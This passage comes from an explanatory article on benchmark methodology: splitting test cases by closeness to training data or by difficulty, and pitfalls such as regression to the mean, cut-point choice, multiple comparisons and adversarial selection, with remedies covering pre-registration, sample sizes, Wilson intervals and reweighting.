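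Combining edits with a split by closeness deals with this problem. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 of the hardest competition problems in MATH, 164 from its training set and 115 from its test set. The simple edits, mostly to the numbers, changed the answer but not the method.

| Model | Training problems: original | Edited | Test problems: original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
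| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, lost 25 points on the edited training problems and none on the edited test problems. If the edits had made the problems harder, both scores should have fallen, so this is strong evidence of memorisation. OpenAI's o1-mini shows no sign of having memorised the answers.

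On a second set of edited problems, where the original method no longer works, o1-mini's accuracy fell to 78.5%. These problems also need more advanced methods, so difficulty explains part of the drop. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of the model's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorisation, such as applying the original technique where it no longer worked. That would be about 6 of the 16 points lost, although 20 errors are too few for a firm estimate.

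### Is it bad to rely on similar cases?

Even when a model does depend on similar training examples, its users may need it to. Hartill and colleagues point out that we may want a model to memorise the answers to very specific factual questions. A chemist improving a known series of molecules also benefits from a program that draws on earlier structures of the same protein.

Feldman goes further and argues that the best possible accuracy can require memorisation. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning that rare types of case together make up a large share of the total. If a training set contains one photograph of a bird from an unusual angle, nothing in the data shows whether the photograph is a one-off or the only example of a type that will come up again. An algorithm that ignores it risks failing on every later case of that type. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 50,000 training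 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

Experiments give some support to the idea that memorising training examples can improve accuracy on new cases. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet training images with the highest memorisation scores, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of random images. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of tumour-detection model using an approximation of Feldman's measure. The kind that memorised more was also more accurate on new patients (83.9% against 76.4%). *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations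 of their features.

A gap between near and far cases can also come from ordinary learning. Suppose a program makes each prediction by averaging similar training examples. The random error of an average of n examples is proportional to 1/√n, so 100 similar examples give an error a tenth as large as one example. The program will be more accurate where it has more data. Yet removing any one of the 100 examples would hardly change its answer, so by Feldman's definition it has memorised almost nothing.

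Fascendini and colleagues discuss a similar objection to the riddle results. Nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, so it is statistically sensible to expect one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick. The effect on a user depends on how often a familiar-looking case turns out to be different. With the success rates in the table, people would do better than the models only if more than 54% of the riddles had no trick. But a low average error rate is not reassuring if the exceptions are the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

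### What if the scores are the same?

Equal scores on near and far cases are evidence that the model does not rely heavily on near copies in its training data. If such copies had raised the score on near cases by 30 points, the two scores would match only if the far cases were about 30 points easier or training had raised the score on them by as much.

Both can happen, as the harder near cases in ZebraLogic and the shared gains on the MuSR murder mysteries showed.

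The measure of closeness may also miss some of the training data. Before the extra training, BART scored slightly higher on far DROP questions (41.7) than on the whole test (40.2). Hartill and colleagues compared the test with their question-answering datasets but not with the text BART saw in pretraining, so they can't rule out that it had seen relevant passages there. Near copies with the wrong answer can also cancel out the benefit of near copies with the right one.

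Equal average scores on near and far cases also can't rule out memorisation of a few cases. If the model solved 3% of near cases only because it had seen a near copy in training, the gap would be only 3 points. That is too small to detect reliably with 100 near and 100 far cases, because the standard error of the gap is about 7 points when success rates are around 50%.

*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) reports memorisation in a model that learns to generate handwritten digits. When trained more slowly, the model fitted new images as well as those it had trained on, which researchers sometimes take as a sign that a model hasn't memorised anything. But one image had a log-probability of about −97, roughly average for its digit, when it was in the training data, and −178 when it wasn't.

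## How can the choice of groups create or exaggerate a pattern?

When an evaluator splits a test set by closeness to the training data, the choice of boundaries between groups can change the trend. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, split the same test sets in two ways. They trained BERT, a small language model, on each benchmark's training set and measured a test case's closeness by its word-count similarity to the most similar training example. One split used boundaries at similarities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the other used quartiles, four groups of equal size.

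The tasks were finding gene names in biomedical sentences (BC2GM), finding chemical names in patents (ChEMU), judging whether a film review is positive (SST2), and picking out texts about protein interactions (BC3ACT). Most scores are F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the items the model identifies that are correct, and recall R is the share of all correct items that it identifies.

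| Test and score | Split | Farthest group | Second | Third | Nearest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC2GM, F1 | Intervals | 74.5 | 82.4 | 87.1 | 78.5 |
| | Quartiles | 75.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| ChEMU, F1 | Intervals | – | 85.6 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| | Quartiles | 91.3 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| SST2, accuracy | Intervals | 85.0 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 96.8 |
| | Quartiles | 92.8 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| BC3ACT, F1 | Intervals | 56.4 | 59.9 | 63.0 | – |
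| | Quartiles | 57.6 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| BC3ACT, accuracy | Intervals | 85.8 | 78.8 | 77.5 | – |
| | Quartiles | 88.8 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 |

A dash marks an interval with no cases or almost none.

### Cut-points

On BC2GM, closeness to the training data seems to help until a sentence is very close, and then to hurt, but the top interval contains only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences. Many of these are fragments with no gene in them, such as a publisher's copyright line. The reported precision and recall would fit a group with 40 gene names, of which the model found 31. Finding five more would have raised recall to 90%, the same as in the interval below. Elangovan and colleagues trace the drop to six sentences that also appear word for word in the training set.

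The steady rise in scores across quartiles doesn't refute the reversal. The top quartile covers similarities from 0.38 to 1 and holds about 1,250 sentences, so the 47 sentences hardly affect its score. Quartiles show the general trend reliably here but give almost no information about near-exact copies, which matter most to someone worried about memorisation.

ChEMU shows the same trend whether cases are grouped by interval or by quartile, but the gap between the farthest and nearest groups is 11.1 points by interval and 6.0 by quartile. Both numbers are correct, but the measured effect of closeness depends on the grouping. The farthest interval with any cases holds the most unusual 10% of the test, while the farthest quartile averages those cases with less unusual ones.

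On SST2, accuracy rises by almost 12 points from the farthest interval to the nearest, but the farthest and nearest quartiles differ by only 0.1 points. The farthest interval holds 1.1% of the reviews, and little of the trend remains without it. Its accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with 3 errors in 20 reviews, and a model with the overall accuracy of 93.2% would make at least 3 errors in 20 about 15% of the time by chance.

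BC3ACT is the strangest of the four because F1 mostly rises with closeness to the training data while accuracy falls. The model is looking for texts about protein interactions, which make up about 15% of the test set and tend to be closer to the training data. Based on the published scores, they make up about 9% of the farthest quartile and 20% of the nearest. Between those two quartiles, the model's recall rises from 81% to 85%, but the share of other texts it wrongly flags rises from about 10% to 25%, which lowers accuracy. F1 still rises because it ignores correct rejections and is easier to score well on when the texts the model is looking for are more common. If the farthest quartile had contained the same share of these texts as the nearest, its F1 would have been about 73 instead of 57.6, well above the nearest quartile's 59.8. An evaluator who reported only F1 would have wrongly concluded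 that the model does better on texts closer to its training data.

### Sorting cases by their results

Sorting cases by whether a model succeeded on them can create a pattern even when all the cases are equally difficult for it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 1,000 cases. After one run, an evaluator calls the 500 or so failures "hard" and the rest "easy". The model scores 0% on the hard cases and 100% on the easy ones in that run, but about 50% on both groups in the next.

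Regression to the mean occurs when we pick cases because of an extreme result that was partly luck. The next result will on average be less extreme, even though the cases haven't become easier and the model hasn't improved.

The problem remains even when some cases are harder than others. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of passing each case in one half of the benchmark and a 20% chance in the other half. The failures from the first run then contain four hard cases for every easy one, so the model scores 32% on them in a second run, and 68% on the cases it passed the first time. The labels are informative, but the gap between the groups is 100 points in the first run and only 36 in the second. Someone who changed the model between the two runs could easily mistake the rise from 0% to 32% for progress on hard cases.

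### Difficulty levels that guarantee their own result

Regression to the mean also affects difficulty labels based on many models, if the evaluator then scores the same models on the labelled questions. In *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) present CMiLBench, a test of Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur with 24,663 cases. They gave the cases to 14 language models and, where a question had a single right answer, set its difficulty by the number of models that got it right. The last column of the table shows what this rule would do to questions that are all equally hard.

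| Level | Models that got it right | Average score that the rule allows | Share of questions if every model has a 50% chance on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 12–14 | 86–100% | 0.6% |
| Easy | 9–11 | 64–79% | 21% |
| Medium | 6–8 | 43–57% | 58% |
| Hard | 3–5 | 21–36% | 21% |
| Very hard | 0–2 | 0–14% | 0.6% |

Li, Cao and colleagues then report that the 14 models' scores decline steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, and take this to show that the levels capture the complexity of the tasks. But the average score had to decline whatever the questions were like. Even if all the questions were equally hard, the 14 models would average 68% on the "easy" ones and 32% on the "hard" ones, while a fifteenth model with the same ability would score 50% on both.

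They also find that commercial models score 1.2 times as high as open-source ones on easy cases and 2.8 times as high on very hard ones, and suggest that scale and alignment mainly help with complex reasoning. Some of the increase comes from the rule too. On a question that at least 9 of 14 models get right, the average is at least 64%, so no model can score more than about 1.6 times the average. On very hard questions the average is at most 14%, so the best model could score seven times the average.

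The levels in CMiLBench probably largely reflect real difficulty, since 14 models of very different sizes rarely all fail by accident. To find out how much, the team could test models that had no part in setting the levels. Running the same 14 again wouldn't help much, because the team turned off random variation in the models' answers, so most of the same failures would recur. Wu and Lo's split of questions by difficulty has the same weakness.

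### Tests built from a model's failures

Some benchmarks include only cases that models got wrong. This keeps a test difficult as models improve, but the score no longer measures performance on ordinary work. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applied an automatic filter that discards cases a weak classifier can solve, and the first pass removed more than half of the cases in most datasets. According to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), such filtering can remove all the cases that test a skill the task needs, because the model used as the filter already has that skill.

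Choosing test cases by one model's failures can also rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose model G solves 90% of ordinary cases, and someone builds a test from the 10% it fails. G scores 0% on that test. Model H solves only 80% of ordinary cases, but if its failures are independent of G's, it scores 80% on the new test.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) presents a test of this kind and, unusually, measures the effect of the selection. The test asks whether a sentence contains a grammatical error. For each of 30 languages, it has 100 sentences, half of them with an error. Professional linguists wrote the sentences and tested each one on five models. A sentence qualified only if at least two models answered incorrectly. Other linguists then checked it without knowing which models had got it wrong. For each language, the team kept the sentences that the most models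 got wrong.

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. The best of 53 models scored only 0.36, or about 68% of answers correct, and more than half of the models scored 0 or lower. The team then gave five models 541 sentences by the same linguists that were not included in the test.

| Model | MCC on the selected sentences | MCC on ordinary sentences | Difference |
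|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Burkert and colleagues conclude that the scores were low because the sentences were deliberately difficult, not because of a general inability to spot errors. That seems right, but the scores on ordinary sentences are probably too high, because none of those sentences had fooled more than one of the five original models. Because selection lowered one set of scores and raised the other, scores on a random sample of everyday errors would likely fall between them.

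This gap arises mainly because the selected sentences are unrepresentative, with a concentration of errors that many models share. Luck between runs explains little of it, since the five models ran with almost no random variation and would usually get the same sentences wrong again. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not one of the five, yet its MCC was 0.51 on sentences that two of them got wrong and −0.03 on sentences that four or five got wrong. These figures are rough because the groups contain different proportions of correct and incorrect sentences. But the drop is too large to ignore, and it is consistent with the below-zero scores at the bottom of the leaderboard. Random guessing would score about 0, and to score lower a model has to make the same mistakes as the five models used to select the sentences.

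The choice of those five models also affected the ranking. Burkert and colleagues rescored every model on the sentences that would have qualified without a given developer's model. Compared with other developers' models, Meta's gained 0.11 on the sentences chosen without Meta's model, and xAI's and DeepSeek's each gained 0.07 on the sentences chosen without theirs. For Google and OpenAI, the effect was about 0.02 or less. The xAI model that helped choose the sentences isn't on the leaderboard, so xAI's entire gain went to related models.

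### Twenty ways to split a test

A test set can be split by question length, subject, publication date, answer format and any number of other properties. If none of them has any effect on a model's success, each split still has a 5% chance of giving a difference that is "significant" at the 5% level. For k independent splits, the chance of at least one such result is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If there are no real differences and each split is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 26% with six splits and 64% with 20. *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction* works through the six-split case for subgroups of patients. On average, one of the 20 splits will be significant, as *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* points out for comparisons of 20 genes. Splits of one benchmark usually overlap. For example, the long questions may also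 be the recent ones. Overlap tends to make the chance lower than 64%, but it stays well above 5% unless the splits are nearly identical.

Trying different cut-points can also create a false pattern, even with a single property. Suppose closeness to training data has no influence on success, and an evaluator tries every cut-point between the nearest tenth of the cases and the farthest tenth, then reports the one with the clearest difference. That difference will look significant at the 5% level roughly 40 to 50% of the time.

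Readers of the final paper see only one split, with a convincing result. *Multiple significance tests* (1995) notes that a single significant result among many tests may be "the one in 20 which we expect by chance alone".

### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from a trial of heart attack treatments, *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988). Of its 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals, half received aspirin for a month and half received a placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of the placebo group. This 23% reduction in the odds of death is very unlikely to be due to chance.

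When the editors of the *Lancet* asked for a table of an aspirin trial's results for different kinds of patient, the researchers agreed on condition that the first line compared patients by star sign, according to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for people born under Gemini or Libra, though this was not statistically significant, and lowered them by 28% for everyone else. CTSU, the Oxford unit that ran the trial, reports 150 deaths among Geminis and Libras given aspirin and 147 among those given the placebo.

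The usual test might not have rejected the idea that aspirin works by star sign, even though nobody believes it. The published figures put the gap in aspirin's effect between Gemini and Libra patients and everyone else at about three standard errors, which would look impressive if the trial had planned that comparison in advance. However, there are 2,047 ways to divide 12 signs into two groups. Even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, the largest gap among them would be more than 2.5 standard errors on average.

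Results for two of the medical subgroups varied about as much as those for the star signs. Aspirin seemed not to help diabetics or people who had already had a heart attack. Without the zodiac for comparison, a doctor might well have stopped giving it to them. The ISIS-2 researchers rejected both findings. Another trial had hinted at the opposite for diabetics, and among patients with an earlier heart attack, aspirin had clearly reduced the number who had another in hospital (38 of 1,454 against 66 of 1,483).

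Splitting results into groups can hide a real effect as well as create a false one, as the star signs show. CancerNetwork quotes the epidemiologist Richard Peto as saying that, for a treatment that works, subgroup analysis "is like a machine for producing false-negative results". The same can happen with a benchmark. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher on near cases than on far cases in each of ten subjects, and each subject has 100 cases of each kind. With success rates around 50%, the difference would be statistically significant in only about three subjects. An evaluator could then conclude that the model had memorised material in history and chemistry but not in law, even though the effect was the same in all ten subjects.

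The ISIS-2 researchers trusted the overall result more than that of any subgroup because they thought a treatment that helps patients overall probably also helps most kinds of patient, though to different degrees. Evaluators have less reason to assume this about closeness to training data. Training examples that nearly copy a test question but give the wrong answer can mislead a model, so closeness may really help in some strata and hurt in others.

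### Choosing the measure and the headline

Even with the same cases and model, the choice of similarity measure can change the conclusion. Elangovan and colleagues sorted the SST2 film reviews by shared single words and also by shared pairs of adjacent words. With word pairs and the fixed intervals, accuracy rises with similarity from 92.3% to 94.8%, 95.4% and 100%. A critic could present this as proof that the model depends on familiar phrases, without mentioning that the last group holds only 0.4% of the reviews. A developer could use single words and quartiles instead, and report 92.8% on the least familiar quarter and 92.9% on the most familiar. With runs of three words, 97.6% of the reviews fall in the lowest interval, which leaves very few to compare them with.

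On BC2GM, the pattern depends on which part of each test case is compared with the training data. Recall rises from 81.1% to 90.6% over the first three intervals when cases are grouped by the similarity of the whole sentence. When they are grouped by the similarity of the gene name itself, recall is 84.5% in the lowest interval and 87.8% in the highest. Both measures are reasonable, just as chemists can reasonably compare two molecules by their fragments or by their pose.

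A developer can also choose how to separate the test data from the training data. AIMed, a collection of sentences about interacting proteins, has no official test set, so researchers make their own. Elangovan and colleagues first split it at random, which can put the same sentence in both the training and test sets with a different pair of proteins marked. BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, got an F1 of 77.9 on this split. Its F1 was 64.4 when they kept everything from one source document in the same set. Two other models also lost 13 to 14 points.

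Anyone reporting results split into groups still has to choose which group to emphasize. A critic could use the M-GATE results to write that most language models can't tell good grammar from bad, and a company could use them to write that its model detects grammatical errors almost perfectly. Both would be quoting real numbers from the same paper. An honest evaluator can exaggerate a pattern in a similar way by trying several measures and keeping the one with the clearest pattern, so it is better to choose a measure before seeing any scores.

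## How should the groups be fixed, sized, weighted and reported?

Evaluators can avoid most of these errors by deciding how to split a test before they see any results. Medical researchers have detailed rules for this, because a false claim about a subgroup can lead doctors to withhold a treatment that works. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, list questions for judging whether a treatment really works better for some patients than for others. Applied to a benchmark, they suggest this procedure:

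1. Write down the question and the pattern you expect.
2. Choose a property that you can measure without the tested model's results.
3. Fix the measure, the cut-points and the number of strata.
4. Repeat the split with a second measure.
5. Test the difference between strata directly.
6. If you found a split by exploring the results, confirm it on fresh cases.

### Decisions to make before running the model

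Evaluators can test whether a model's success rate is at least 10 percentage points lower on programming tasks with no semantic duplicate in the training data than on tasks with one. This question specifies the property, the direction of the difference and the smallest difference that matters, whereas "Does the model generalise?" is too vague to test. In *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, institutes from nine countries and the European Union also advise evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to measure its components separately.

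Stating the expected direction of a subgroup difference makes the prediction easier to refute. Researchers comparing two drugs for septic shock, vasopressin and norepinephrine, expected vasopressin to have a bigger advantage in severe cases, but its advantage seemed to be in milder ones. Schandelmaier and colleagues consider a subgroup difference least credible when it contradicts the prediction, as this one did.

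The property used to group tasks must not depend on how the model performed. In a trial of intensive insulin treatment, the treated patients had higher mortality among those who spent less than three days in intensive care, and lower mortality among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were not comparable. Splitting coding tasks by the number of steps the agent took would be the same mistake. If the agent gives up early on tasks it can't solve, the "short" group will contain many failures, however simple its tasks are.

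Cut-points should be chosen for reasons that don't come from the results. Researchers testing the cancer drug everolimus divided patients at the 75th percentile of a genetic score because a search had shown that this cut-point gave the largest difference. A better example is a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, whose protocol specified dividing patients by the time between injury and treatment. The drug reduced the risk of death from bleeding by 32% when given within an hour of injury and by 21% when given between one and three hours, but seemed to raise it by 44% when given later. The researchers repeated the analysis with time as a continuous variable and got a similar result.

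Schandelmaier and colleagues prefer analyses that use the full range of a variable to those that divide it at cut-points. For a benchmark, that means regressing results on the closeness or difficulty score itself. A straight line can miss a reversal among the cases closest to the training data, so it makes sense to report results for a few strata as well.

They also recommend testing no more than three properties, or correcting for the number tested. One trial of carotid artery surgery tested more than 20 and found that patients on low-dose aspirin benefited less. A later trial that assigned aspirin doses at random found the opposite.

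Repeating the split with a second measure shows whether the pattern depends on the choice of the first. For difficulty, human labels and model failures can disagree a lot. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, from the results of 22 language models (*New Report*, February 2026). The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. An evaluator who finds the same decline with both measures has much better evidence than one who finds it with only one. If the measures disagree, the evaluator should report both results.

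### Testing the difference directly

If a new model beats an old one by a significant margin on near cases but not on far ones, that doesn't by itself show that the new model has improved only on familiar material. The example below assumes success rates around 50% and treats the two models' results as independent.

| | Near cases (300) | Far cases (100) | Difference between strata |
|---|---|---|---|
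| New model's lead | 10 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Standard error | 4.1 points | 7.1 points | 8.2 points |
| Significant at the 5% level? | Yes | No | No |

The leads are almost the same. Only the near one is significant, mainly because there are three times as many near cases. The last column has the relevant test, which medical researchers call a test for interaction. To compare a single model's success rates in two strata, the equivalent is

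z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Schandelmaier and colleagues are stricter, and call chance an unlikely explanation only when the p-value is 0.005 or less, which needs a z of about 2.8. The test doesn't rule out confounders such as difficulty.

The evaluator also has to choose in advance whether to measure gains in percentage points or in odds. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 80% to 90% on near cases and from 20% to 36% on far ones. The gains are 10 and 16 points, but the odds of success rise by a factor of 2.25 in both groups. Points are easier for users to interpret, while odds fit the Rasch model and similar regressions.

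Evaluators can explore the data for unexpected patterns as long as they test any they find on cases not used in the search. The simplest way is to set aside a random half of the benchmark at the start. Doctors once acted on a pattern that had not been tested this way. An early trial found that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women, and many doctors withheld it from women for years, until later studies failed to find the difference. Evaluators have less excuse for skipping this step, because running a model on a few hundred new questions may take an afternoon, while repeating a trial takes years.

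Rules for subgroup analysis don't guarantee good practice. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* reports that nearly half of large cancer trials from 2004 to 2020 presented subgroup results in their main article, but fewer than 1% of trials controlled for the number of comparisons. Most of the claimed differences between subgroups had low or very low credibility by the ICEMAN criteria.

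### How many cases does each stratum need?

The 95% margin of error for a success rate p measured on n cases is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but only 45 that should take a person more than an hour. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points for all 500 tasks and ±15 for those 45. A score can therefore be fairly precise for the whole benchmark and very imprecise for its hard tasks.

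Detecting a gap between two strata takes more cases than most people expect. For an 80% chance of a significant result when the true gap is d, each stratum needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 the 80% chance of detection. For success rates on either side of 50%, the formula gives these sizes:

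| True gap between strata | Cases needed in each stratum |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 95 |
| 30 points | about 40 |

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends doing this calculation before a study, for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

Related cases provide less information than independent ones. If cases come in groups of m that share a source, and results within each group have a correlation of r, then n cases provide as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For example, 390 tasks, with ten from each of 39 software projects and a correlation of 0.2, provide as much information as about 139 independent tasks. Running the same tasks again doesn't solve this. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population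 of similar questions. More runs per question can make the estimate of the first as precise as we like, but the estimate of the second also depends on which questions were included, and only more questions can reduce that uncertainty.

### What to do when far cases are scarce

Extra near cases can only partly make up for a shortage of far ones. With 250 far cases, an evaluator needs about 880 near ones to detect a 10-point gap. With fewer than about 195 far cases, no number of near cases is enough. A test with 455 near cases and 45 far ones can reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more.

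The best remedy is to write or collect more cases far from the training data, even if that makes them more common in the test than in real use, because the evaluator can correct the mix afterwards with weights. If that's impossible, the evaluator can merge strata before the run to get larger groups, or avoid dividing the cases by running a regression on the continuous score. Neither method can make up for missing data on very unfamiliar cases. The remaining option is to report the wide interval and say that the result is inconclusive. *BudgetBench* (2026) points out that two scores aren't shown to be equal just because the interval for their difference contains zero.

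Small strata also need different statistics. *BudgetBench* recommends bootstrap intervals for comparisons, which come from repeatedly drawing random samples, with replacement, from the observed results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against them for tests with fewer than 100 cases, on the evidence of extensive simulations. One extreme example shows the problem. If a model solves ten out of ten far cases, every bootstrap sample also contains only successes, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The margin-of-error formula above fails in the same way. The Wilson interval doesn't:

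(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model gets ten out of ten cases right, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 72% to 100%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. For a stratum that small, a list of the individual cases and their results is more useful than a percentage.

### How far can the wrong mix distort a comparison?

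With a success rate for each stratum, we can estimate the score for any mix of strata by replacing the shares wᵢ in the formula for the average score with target shares vᵢ. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out what happens without this correction. Instead of a few strata, they use a continuous difficulty scale from 0, the easiest item in a benchmark, to 1, the hardest, and estimate each item's position with item response theory. A benchmark of n items is then a distribution that puts a weight of 1/n at each item's difficulty.

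They compare this distribution with a target using the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match the target. For two sets of equal size, W is the average distance between items paired in order of difficulty. For example, five evenly spread target items would be at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If a benchmark has items at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so W is 0.22.

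Let D be one model's lead over another. Sun and colleagues prove that

|D on the benchmark − D on the target| ≤ L × W

where L is the fastest rate at which the lead changes along the difficulty scale. In words, the wrong mix can distort a comparison only as far as the mix is wrong and the lead depends on difficulty. The mathematics benchmark MATH-500 has a W of 0.164 from an even spread. If a model's lead grows steadily by 50 points from the easiest item to the hardest, L is 0.5 and the distortion is at most 8.2 points. A larger lead on MATH-500 could not reverse under an even spread of difficulty, but a smaller one might.

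This is a worst-case limit, and evaluators rarely know L. If the lead jumps suddenly at some difficulty, L is very large and the bound is useless. The bound also doesn't account for random error. Sun and colleagues' version for real data adds a term for this. At 95% confidence, the term is about 12 points for 500 questions with one attempt each, so the theorem can't settle most close leaderboard comparisons. Calculating both models' scores under the target mix is more informative if every stratum has enough cases.

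The team measured 25 popular benchmarks, mostly using the results of 12 models, and found that 10 were at least 0.10 from an even spread. ScienceQA was the farthest at 0.178, and CORE-Bench Hard was the closest at 0.036. Each benchmark's scale runs from its own easiest item to its hardest, so these distances depend on the extremes. Adding one extremely hard item would push all the others towards the easy end.

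### Gaps in coverage

Reweighting cannot help with difficulty levels at which a benchmark has no items. Sun and colleagues call the longest empty stretch of the difficulty scale G. Suppose a model improves only within an interval of width w on that scale. If w is larger than G, the interval must contain at least one item, so enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement. Otherwise the interval may contain no items, in which case no number of runs can reveal it. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a G of at least 0.10. The largest was 0.217, for AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

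Their remedy, BenchFill, has a language model write items to fill the gaps:

1. Take the midpoint of the largest gap as the target difficulty.
2. Pick the four existing items closest to it, and have the language model rewrite each into four variants.
3. Discard variants with wrong answers, have the original panel of models attempt the rest, and estimate their difficulty.
4. Add the variants to the pool and repeat, for up to eight rounds, until one is within 0.01 of the target.
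5. Have experts check that item before adding it to the benchmark.

Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. The best possible reduction was 35%, and rewriting random items without feedback reduced it by 18%.

It's less clear how often such gaps hide real progress. Under the Rasch model, which the team used to estimate difficulty, a more capable model improves at every level of difficulty, so no improvement could fall entirely within a gap. To show that a gap can hide progress, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three models to improve around a gap in three 30-problem mathematics tests. The original tests didn't detect the improvement, but each test detected it after the team added one BenchFill item.

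However, the published gains imply that nearly all of the improvement came from the added item. On AIME26, the model went from solving that item in 0 of 32 attempts to solving it in all 32, while its results on the other 30 problems barely changed. This looks more like the effect of training on something close to that item than a general improvement at one level of difficulty. Variants of old problems can also be semantic duplicates of training data, so an evaluator should check how close they are to that data as well as how difficult they are.

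### An even spread or a real workload?

Sun and colleagues use an even spread as the target when nobody knows which difficulty levels matter. They prove that this is the safest choice when we know two models' average difference over the whole scale but not where on the scale it occurs, because any other target could understate that difference.

An even spread of difficulty is reasonable for a general-purpose leaderboard or for tracking a model during training. Sun and colleagues tested it by removing items from eight mathematics benchmarks until the remaining items were spread more evenly across difficulty levels. The average correlation between each benchmark's ranking of 12 models and the ranking from the other seven benchmarks rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Minerva-Math alone accounted for more than half of that rise. Reweighting the items instead would avoid discarding data.

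Someone choosing a model for a particular job should weight each group by how often it occurs in that job. A company could take a random sample of a few hundred past requests, sort them by the same rule as the benchmark, and use each group's share as its weight. If 70% of its requests are easy, equal weights would give hard cases too much influence. A hospital might reasonably give rare, dangerous cases extra weight, but that is a judgement about the harm mistakes cause and belongs in a separate score.

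The same workload can have a different mix of cases near to and far from the training data for each model. Weighting two models' scores by the same shares of near and far cases shows which would do better with equal exposure. A buyer choosing a model for a job should instead use each model's own shares, because a model trained on more relevant material has a real advantage on that work. If the training data are secret, the buyer can calculate the scores for several plausible mixes and see whether the choice of model changes.

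### A model results table

The table below uses invented data for one model on a test of 1,000 cases. The evaluator fixed three levels of closeness in advance and ran each case once. The baseline copies the answer of the most similar training example. The intervals for the strata are Wilson intervals.

| | Cases | Success rate | 95% interval | Copying baseline | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
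| Near | 500 | 86% | 83–89% | 55% | 60% |
| Middle | 300 | 66% | 60–71% | 20% | 28% |
| Far | 200 | 46% | 39–53% | 5% | 13% |
| Benchmark mix (50/30/20) | 1,000 | 72% | 69–75% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Workload mix (10/30/60) | same cases | 56% | 52–60% | 14.5% | – |

The gap between near and far cases is 40 points, with a 95% interval from 32 to 48, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The user should expect a success rate of about 56%, not the 72% that a leaderboard would show. That estimate is less precise, even though it comes from the same 1,000 cases, because 60% of its weight rests on the 200 far ones. For independent strata, its standard error is

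√(v₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + vₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ)

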